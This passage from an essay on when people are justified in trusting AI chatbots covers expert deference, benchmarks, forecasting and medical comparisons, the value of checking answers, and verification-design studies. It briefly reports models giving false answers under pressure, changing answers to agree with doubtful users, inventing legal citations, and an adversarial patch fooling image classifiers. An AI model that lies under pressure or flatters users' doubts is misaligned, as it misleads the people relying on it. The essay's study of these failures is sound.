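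But the user would have to find out whether a particular machine was "designed to produce true statements" and is "working as it should". Williams's description also doesn't fit current chatbots well. In the MASK tests, models gave false answers under pressure after giving the right ones in neutral conditions, even though they hadn't broken down.

### Why calculators and thermometers are different

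People trust calculators and thermometers without thinking about it, and they seem entitled to. It may then look arbitrary not to trust a chatbot in the same way.

People know a good deal about calculators, though. A sum has one right answer, which anyone with a pencil can work out, and a calculator applies the same rules to every sum. Millions of people have checked calculators' results against their own, against other calculators and against the change they were given. When a machine gets arithmetic wrong, someone usually notices. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, and Intel eventually replaced the chips.

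A thermometer measures one thing, and the temperature causes the reading. Alan Millar, whose work Freiman discusses, makes this point about a car's fuel gauge, which shows half full because of the amount of fuel in the tank. Anyone can check a kitchen thermometer by putting it in icy water and seeing whether it shows about zero. The answer "4,000 milligrams" has no similar connection to the woman who reads it. Her weight and the flu remedy she took at lunch didn't influence the answer, because she never mentioned them.

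A few successful tests also reveal less about a chatbot than about a calculator. Magnus points out that an ordinary source's reliability would end exactly where the user's knowledge does only by coincidence, so its good answers on familiar points support its answers on unfamiliar ones. But he found that ChatGPT 3.5 could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then badly misdescribe a related thesis that only a few papers discuss by name. That model is long out of date, but language models are still most likely to have to guess when a fact is rare.

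People trust calculators by default, but they don't extend that trust to every machine. Nobody makes a serious decision based on a fortune-telling machine at a fair. Most people haven't tested a calculator systematically, but they grew up among teachers, shopkeepers and engineers who rely on calculators and would have complained if they gave wrong answers. Sosa allows a user to learn from others that an instrument works, but what others can tell her about a general chatbot is much more mixed.

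People could reasonably treat a narrower chatbot in a similar way. If a pharmacy's chatbot only read out the passage of the official leaflet that matched the customer's question, the pharmacy could test it on every leaflet in stock. A customer who knew this would have good reason to believe its answer about paracetamol, but not to trust any opinion it gave about her toothache.

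## What makes trust in a human expert warranted, and how much of it AI has

If the woman with toothache asks a pharmacist, he may tell her that eight tablets a day is too many for someone who weighs 47 kg. She can't judge his reasons, which concern how the liver breaks down paracetamol, but she would still be sensible to believe him. So if there is something wrong with believing a chatbot, it can't just be that she is unable to follow how it got its answer.

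### Believing experts without their reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that a person has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that somebody else has good reason to believe it. Her reason comes from what she knows about the expert, for example that he has studied the matter properly.

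Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. This applies to scientists too. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. But they only cancel a reason for deferring that the expert's competence had already provided, so a source with no bad motives and no known competence gives the layperson no reason to defer. A chatbot's lack of colleagues to protect may still be part of its appeal, since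 someone who can't assess arguments may feel that bad motives were all she had to worry about.

For Hardwig, an expert's authority comes from long and systematic inquiry. A language model answering without a search hasn't inquired into paracetamol in that sense, so someone who asks it about the drug needs another reason to think it is likely to be right.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The woman could use the same list if a chatbot says eight tablets and the pharmacist says six, or if two chatbots disagree.

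Goldman doubted that a novice could get far by following the experts' arguments, because the novice can't judge most of the premises. But she can watch the experts debate. If one expert has a reply to every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject.

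Both signs are nearly useless with a chatbot. It is just as quick and smooth when it is wrong, and it can produce a reply to almost any objection. The AI adviser in Jones and colleagues' first experiment persuaded people about as often with wrong arguments as with right ones. She can still use the parts of an argument that she can check for herself, such as a claim that the leaflet warns about body weight.

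*Agreement* among sources is weaker evidence if they depend on one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a thousand of them adds no evidence beyond hearing from him. A second source adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so several of them may repeat the same common mistake. In Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill suggests that a chatbot's answer tells the user what a lot of people say on a topic, which is useful if those people are coherent and diverse. Asking a second chatbot may mean polling many of the same people again. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mentions an extreme case from forecasting, in which the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994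 (1 would be a perfect match) with the prediction-market prices that researchers had shown it. Anyone who had already seen those prices would have learned almost nothing from the model.

*Appraisals* include ratings by other experts, and also degrees and licences, which Goldman treats as a sign that established experts were satisfied with the person's training. Benchmarks and independent evaluators provide some of this evidence for AI. In some ways their evidence is better, because an evaluator can ask a model thousands of questions and repeat the test the next week. But the questions, or very similar ones, may have been in the model's training data. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) avoids this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

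An exam also tests only a sample of what an expert needs to be able to do. Pharmacy exams don't test whether candidates can count the letters in a word, because any person who passes the rest can do that. But DeepSeek-V3 couldn't count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A model can have one ability and lack others that a person with that ability would have, so a good exam result supports fewer conclusions about what else the model can do.

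On *interests and biases*, Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. The researchers needn't have lied, since interests can also distort sincere opinions.

AI developers have the same kind of interest in how their products perform. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That may well be right, but a company that sells a product can usually choose which tests to run and which results to announce. So even though the tool itself has no motives, a patient would have better evidence if someone without a stake got the same result.

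Goldman thought that *track records* might be the best evidence. But a novice who can't answer questions in the field seems unable to tell whether the expert answered earlier ones correctly. Goldman's solution is that novices can later check some answers that only an expert could give at first. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who couldn't have diagnosed her car can tell whether it starts after the repair.

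Few of the questions people ask chatbots about medicines are settled as visibly as forecasts are, so users depend on records that researchers compile. A record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Even within forecasting, results can differ by type of question. In a tournament in spring 2026, Metaculus found that a team of AI systems did better than professional forecasters on questions that asked for a number, but worse on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Metaculus warns that the samples were small.

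### What institutions add

Hardly anyone goes through Goldman's list before believing a pharmacist, and they don't need to, because institutions have already done much of the checking. In Britain, a pharmacist must earn a degree, complete a year of supervised training and pass a registration exam, and the regulator can remove anyone unfit from the register. A customer who is harmed can sue. A pharmacist who is often wrong will probably get a bad reputation among local doctors. He has also learned to ask what else a customer is taking, and to refer her to a doctor when he doesn't know the answer. Those referrals make the answers he does give more credible.

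Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes similar controls on scientists, including training, peer review, and records that let other experts check the work. These controls reduce how much scientists need to trust one another, but someone still has to trust the reviewers.

AI has only some of this support. Developers test their models and have reputations to lose. But Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* says there is no clear rulebook for who is responsible when an AI gets a diagnosis wrong. In the EBU and BBC's news tests, chatbots also tended to answer even when they lacked the information to do so. A fault in a popular model affects far more people than one bad pharmacist could, although once the developer finds it, a single update can correct it for everyone.

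Human institutions also fail. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whom Goldman mentions, argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but that the scientific evidence for their expertise was weak. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that simple extrapolation from past trends was more accurate than the experts. They had degrees, jobs and reputations, but nobody before Tetlock had systematically checked their accuracy. A whole field can also share a bias, which makes agreement among its members misleading in much the same way as agreement among chatbots.

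### When refusing AI is the mistake

If track records are the best evidence, people should rely on them even when they favour the machine. On some tasks, the machine's record is now better than that of human experts, or very nearly as good.

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. Typical questions are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. They combine the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and do the same for ten leading bots, which they choose by results on a separate set of questions.

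In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the team of professional forecasters beat the team of bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The professionals had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, because a moderate advantage for either team could also have produced the result, as Metaculus pointed out about the spring result. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually in the summer.

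The bots also varied widely in quality. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding more bots made the team much worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a stronger claim in July, based on the institute's own benchmark. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that provides their forecasts to clients, objected that the institute had compared the latest AI with human forecasts from July 2024, which individuals had made largely alone and updated little. It also thought too many questions could be answered from standard data, such as football statistics and temperature records. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the age of the human forecasts is a real weakness. Wilson's comparison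 doesn't have that problem because both sides forecast the same events in the same season.

Few people can consult a professional forecaster, so the realistic alternative to an AI's forecast is often one's own guess. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup. Someone who rejects one of those systems' forecasts in favor of her own hunch will probably be less accurate. An AI can also do more research than she can. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. It adds that the systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

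In medicine, where the stakes are higher, researchers from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston compared OpenAI's o1, already an old model by 2026, with two experienced doctors. In the study, published in *Science*, the model and the doctors worked from the same records of 76 real emergency patients. Eastern Eye reports that at triage, when there was little information, the model made the right diagnosis in 67% of cases and the doctors in 50–55%, or about 51 patients compared with 38 to 42. With more detail, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70–79%. That second gap could be as small as two patients, so the evidence for the model's advantage is stronger at triage.

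KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes one of the cases, in which a patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model found a history of lupus in the patient's records and suggested that lupus was causing inflammation of the heart, which turned out to be right. A doctor can investigate such a suggestion before acting on it, so a second opinion can be valuable even from a system that is sometimes wrong. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the head of a medical AI company thinks it borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to get such second opinions already. The executive has a product to sell, but the reasoning is sound wherever the AI's track record remains good.

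A more recent study, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), compared physicians with four general-purpose AI models and one clinical AI system, Doctorina, on 149 primary care cases. The table gives scores out of 100 for choosing what to investigate and how to begin treatment.

| | Investigation | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 |
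| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

All five systems scored higher than the physicians, which is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of machines in medicine. But on treatment, Gemini was less than 2 points ahead of the physicians and nearly 24 behind Opus. A patient who knew only that a treatment plan came from an AI wouldn't know whether to expect it to be much better than a physician's or about the same.

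These results don't transfer directly to someone typing at home. In the emergency study, the model read records that hospital staff had compiled, including vital signs and a nurse's note. The woman with toothache has to supply the facts herself, and she doesn't know that her weight and her flu remedy matter. The doctors in the study were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't see or examine the patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told KIOS that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

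### Whether an AI can be an authority

Philosophers call a source an *epistemic authority* for someone if it knows more than she does about a subject, or answers questions about it better, and can pass this on to her. On the usual definition, it passes this on by testimony, which seems to rule out a machine that has no beliefs or intentions.

According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Rico Hauswald starts from the observation that people already defer to things that don't testify or don't have beliefs, and he redefines authority so that AI systems can count alongside people. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued in 2024 that even a very accurate AI system can't be a genuine expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. They would reserve the title for a person and an AI system working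 together, provided the person has mastered the system.

The disagreement is about whether an authority has to understand its subject or only has to give better answers. For a user, understanding matters largely because it helps with unfamiliar cases. A pharmacist who understands why weight affects the dose can advise a customer whose situation isn't covered in any leaflet. Calling an AI an authority wouldn't help that customer if tests showed that it handled unusual cases badly. But if tests showed that it handled them as well as the pharmacist does, it is hard to see why a customer who only wants the right dose should mind its lack of understanding.

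Bell likewise argues that redefining such terms does little to settle when people should rely on AI. He proposes treating an AI *as if* it were a human witness or expert, then asking which similarities and differences matter to that question. Applying Goldman's five kinds of evidence to a chatbot is one way to do this.

Much also depends on what deferring involves. Some philosophers think that an authority's judgement should *replace* a person's own reasons, while others think the person should add it to them. Replacement makes sense if the authority has already taken those reasons into account, as a doctor who has examined a patient will have done. A chatbot may be much better than the patient at questions about doses, but if it doesn't know that she weighs 47 kg, she would be wrong to set that fact aside.

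### Relying on systems that nobody fully understands

Scientists face a harder version of the problem because they increasingly use AI systems that even the developers can't fully explain. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *essentially opaque* to someone if human limits prevent that person from ever knowing everything relevant about how it works. Large neural networks fit this description because nobody can follow all their calculations, whereas a driver can learn how a carburettor works.

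Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists can still be justified in relying on an opaque process. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is a version of the idea that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. As Koskinen explains, they identify four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable:

- *verification and validation*, which mean checking that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match the world;
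- *robustness analysis*, which tests whether the results hold up when conditions change;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses of such methods;
- expert knowledge.

The methods that supply this evidence must also be reliable. Scientists would learn little about a weather simulation's accuracy, for example, by comparing its predictions with readings from a broken thermometer.

These sources apply less well to chatbots. Programmers can check a weather simulation against its equations, but no set of equations gives the correct answer to every question a user might ask. Validation and robustness tests are still possible. For example, a researcher can compare the drug doses a chatbot gives with those in the official leaflets, then reword the questions to see whether the answers change.

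Robustness tests can reveal strange failures. Koskinen describes a small, colourful patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made image-recognition programs label almost any scene containing it a toaster. The developers could then guard against that patch, but since nobody fully understood why it worked, they had reason to suspect that there were other weaknesses they hadn't found.

Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque AI, but she objects that scientists need more from one another than reliability. Many philosophers of science hold that research depends on trust in a moral sense, because scientists can't check all of their colleagues' work and need to be able to hold them responsible for it. When a scientist uses an instrument she doesn't understand, she trusts the people who built it and do understand it, but an essentially opaque system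 has no builders who understand it. Some choices in research also involve values. For example, a program that looks for tumours in scans can be set to miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, and somebody ought to be answerable for that choice. Koskinen concludes that no current theory both fits the way scientists use AI and preserves the trust that science depends on.

One reply is that human minds are opaque too, since nobody can say exactly how a mathematician came up with a proof. Koskinen answers that in science, a claim's justification is public and doesn't depend on what went on in the scientist's head. By the same reasoning, AI is much less troubling when it only suggests ideas, because mathematicians can check an AI's proof even if nobody can follow the process that produced it. Her worry applies when the output is itself the evidence, as when astronomers accept a program's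 classification of a million galaxies that nobody will check individually.

Even then, Koskinen's argument shows only that something is missing from the usual account of who answers for the classifications. It doesn't show that they are likely to be wrong, or that it is unreasonable to believe them after thorough testing. She may also be asking for too much when she says that taking *full* responsibility requires understanding how the system works. Researchers still disagree about exactly how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors recommend it and take responsibility for doing so, because trials and decades of use have established what it does at a given dose. A hospital could take responsibility for a diagnostic AI on similar grounds, though much of the testing would have to be repeated whenever the developer replaced the model, a difficulty doctors don't have with paracetamol because the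 drug stays the same.

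## When and how to check an AI's claim

A hospital can test a diagnostic AI on thousands of past cases, but someone reading a single answer has to decide whether to check it, and she can't check everything. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

### What a check is worth

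Let *q* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong claim, and *c* the cost of the check. Someone who acts without checking loses *qL* on average. Someone who checks pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, which averages *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check therefore saves *qdL* on average, and it pays when:

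*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he qualifies for a tax relief. The claim has a 0.05 chance of being wrong, and reading the official guidance would catch the error with probability 0.9 but take £10 worth of his time. If a mistaken claim would cost him £2,000, checking saves him 0.05 × 0.9 × £2,000 = £90 on average. If it would cost him £20, checking saves only £0.90, so he should skip it. Checking is worthwhile when more than about £222 is at stake.

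He probably won't know *q* exactly, but he often doesn't need to. With £2,000 at stake, checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.6% of such answers are wrong, and researchers found far higher error rates for voting and news questions. Checking wouldn't be worthwhile if only £20 were at stake, even if half the answers were wrong.

The woman with toothache can check the chatbot's answer by reading the leaflet, which takes a minute. If she values that minute at 50p and the harm from an overdose at £20,000, checking is worthwhile even if the chatbot gets only one such answer in 10,000 wrong.

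A check can lead someone to reject a right answer, perhaps because she misreads the leaflet, and the rule doesn't account for this. If a right answer has probability *f* of being rejected this way, and rejecting it costs her *M*, she should subtract (1 − *q*)*fM* from the value of the check. With *f* at 0.1 and *M* at £100, the value of the tax check falls by £9.50, from £90 to £80.50. A loss of that size hardly matters for a large decision, but it would wipe out the benefit of checking for a small one.

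Someone with a large batch of similar answers can check a random sample to estimate *q*. If 10% of the answers were wrong, 30 randomly chosen ones would all be right only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If all 30 are right, that is good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, but weak evidence that it is below 1%.

### Sources that make the same mistakes

The chance that a check catches an error depends largely on whether the second source tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two sources each answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and their errors are independent. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%.

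If the two sources always err together, they always agree, so the second adds nothing and the chance that they are right stays at 90%. If the second source repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong 5% of the time and both are right 85% of the time. Their agreement is then right 0.85/0.90, or about 94.4%, of the time. In the checking rule, *d* is 0.9 for the independent source, 0.5 for the one that repeats half the errors, and 0 for the one that repeats them all.

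Asking the same model again is usually the weakest check. It can expose a guess, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. But the model will probably repeat any common misconception it has learned, and if it changes its answer when the user sounds doubtful, it may only be agreeing with the user.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a 2026 case in Louisiana in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

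Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again, but it helps less when the two make the same mistakes, which can happen because they are trained on overlapping text. It helps to word the question neutrally and leave out the first model's answer, so that the second model can't simply agree with it.

Yazan and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of check. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could also use anything else on the internet, and a browser extension recorded what they opened. Those who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI search summaries, were more accurate, while opening more ordinary web pages made no difference. The researchers conclude that checking with other AI tools can be a good strategy. However, individual participants were no more accurate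 on the questions where they opened more AI sources than usual, so people who consult several AI systems may simply be better at such questions.

The failure of ordinary web pages is easier to explain. For each question, the researchers had the chatbot give the misleading answer that was most common in the search results. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot answered Venezuela, and Wikipedia's list also put Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer, so anyone who checked there would have seen the chatbot's error confirmed.

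The results of a web search may also include another AI answer. *Just Checking* (2025), a blog post on information-seeking, points out that chatbots and search engines increasingly draw on overlapping sources that AI has already shaped. Yazan and colleagues had to send participants to a special tab of Google's results so that the first page they saw had no AI summary.

Opening the source a chatbot cites is a good way to check whether the chatbot invented or misread something. When Gemini wrote that Donald Trump had put tariffs on "fentanyl-related items", reading the White House page would have exposed the mistake. But if the cited page is wrong or out of date, a chatbot that reports it accurately will be wrong too, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. The user therefore also has to check who published the page and when.

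A primary document, such as a medicine's leaflet, a statute or a court's judgment, is usually the best check because any errors in it are unrelated to the chatbot's. Sometimes it also settles the question. A judgment can't be wrong about what the judge wrote in it, so the only remaining risk is that the reader misunderstands it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has an unusually strong kind of check. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program then checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The part of the program that makes the final check, its *kernel*, is small, and in one such system, HOL Light, it is a few hundred lines of code.

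A formal proof changes what a reader has to trust. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof depended on large computer calculations, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain of it but couldn't verify everything. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in formal languages, and in 2014 computers finished checking it. A reader can now rely on the kernel, the part of the software that checks each step, instead of on the care of Hales and the referees. Anyone can inspect the kernel or run the proof through a checker written by someone else.

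The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a famous mathematician or an unreliable chatbot wrote it. A proof that passes is just as valid if the model also produced a thousand failed attempts. So people can trust an AI's theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if they don't trust the AI.

People can trust a kernel because it does one narrow job by public rules and many people have examined it, not because it is a machine. Those reasons don't apply to a chatbot.

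People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one she intended. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is provable because no such primes exist. Reviewers therefore read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the proof doesn't rely on an added assumption. For a long proof, this takes far less work than reading every step.

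Few everyday questions allow a check like this, because nobody can write "this woman can safely take eight tablets" in Lean and prove it. But many tasks have a milder version of the same advantage, because their answers are much easier to check than to find. A lawyer may need hours to find a case that supports an argument, but only a minute to look up whether a case suggested by an AI exists.

### Getting people to check

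A check is only useful if people carry it out. In *Chat but Verify*, a 2026 experiment at Penn State, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one of several prepared questions and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The assistant was either chatty or more impersonal. Each person also saw one of four designs: no way to verify the answer, a small warning icon, an optional verification button, or a verification button they had to click before continuing.

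McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button; seeing the icon alone wasn't enough. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. People who choose to click may already be more suspicious, which could explain part of the difference. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show how the button would affect trust in true answers.

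The design of the page seems to affect how many people look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims and could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

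Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The gap of nearly 38 points is larger than any in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, though choosing to do more research is a milder step than rejecting an answer. Every participant had the documents, so there was no comparison group to show how much the documents helped. The task may also have made people more careful, because the researchers asked them to judge claims and not just to get something done. Even so, participants declined to use more than a quarter of the right verdicts.

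Written explanations made people less likely to check for themselves. Without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. The explanations didn't change how often people used right or wrong verdicts.

### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with sources. They asked 308 Americans factual questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had got right. An AI assistant answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three genuine and generally accurate sources, some with both and some with neither.

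| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

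Whether people do better with sources alone or with an explanation as well depends on how often the assistant is right. With sources alone, people were right 73.4% of the time when the assistant was right and 31.8% when it was wrong. With an explanation as well, the figures were 79.9% and 23.1%. If these rates held for other assistants, the two designs would do equally well when the assistant was right about 57% of the time. If the assistant was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 74% of the time with sources and an explanation but 69% with sources alone, because people given only sources reject more correct answers.

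Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. When the assistant was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who clicked also did better when the assistant was right, so clicking didn't seem to make people reject right answers. But most people who opened an accurate source on a question the assistant had got wrong still gave the wrong answer, so *d* may be much lower in practice than the quality of the source suggests.

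Links can also reassure people who never open them. *Just Checking* describes a 2025 study by Li and Aral in which citations increased trust in AI answers even when the citations were wrong or invented. For *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither citations nor disclaimers made people more likely to choose an answer to verify, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. Checking these answers less is partly reasonable, since an answer that really comes from a credible source is less likely to be wrong, but a chatbot can misreport what the source says.

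Contradictions in an AI's explanation are another useful sign that its answer may be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally and in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain some of this gap.

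### Warnings, doubts and thinking first

A measure that makes people reject more of everything reduces overreliance at the cost of underreliance.

General warnings are the easiest measure to introduce and among the least effective. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots provided by companies, hospitals and other organisations in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, because a person can doubt an answer and still act on it. In one study they describe, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the falsehoods they read. General scepticism can also make people doubt true statements.

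More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task, though they add that the evidence on such cues is still limited. A note that a chatbot often misses interactions between medicines would give the woman with toothache a reason to check whether she can also take her flu remedy, without making her doubt everything else it says.

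A system can also express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people answering medical questions. When answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Whether such doubts make people rely on a system too little depends on how well they match its errors. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that verdicts with high certainty were no more likely to be right. Participants who followed the certainty figures therefore disregarded right verdicts as well as wrong ones.

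A *cognitive forcing* design makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs can reduce overreliance on an AI's nutrition suggestions. The likely drawback is underreliance. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had answered wrongly adopted the AI's correct answer only about a third of the time. Thinking first is probably most useful when the person knows the subject well. Shaw and Nave's combination of rewards and feedback did better on both overreliance and underreliance, but few chatbots can tell a user straight away whether an answer was right.

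A friendly tone can make all of these measures less effective. In the Penn State experiment, people found false information more credible when it came from the chattier assistant. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation suppressing the negative form of the machine heuristic. People may therefore trust a chatbot more because it seems less like a machine.

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. In their statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, other things being equal. The effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. So warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained how they had decided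 whether to trust it, and four of them saw its cheerfulness as a reason to trust it less.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have the training, the databases and a professional duty to check their citations, yet many have cited cases that an AI invented. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions involving such material. Vaquill, a legal technology company, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total had roughly tripled since late December 2025, when it was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

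This count is not an error rate, because it leaves out fake citations that no one noticed and the many filings in which a lawyer used AI and checked the results. Charlotin records mostly decisions in which a court dealt with hallucinated material, and a few in which someone alleged AI use but no one confirmed it. Judges and opponents have also become more alert, which probably accounts for some of the growth.

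In Britain, a separate tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a £16 million High Court dispute in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. A senior Crown prosecutor also cited a case that didn't exist. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, suggests that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have thought of the search as using AI.

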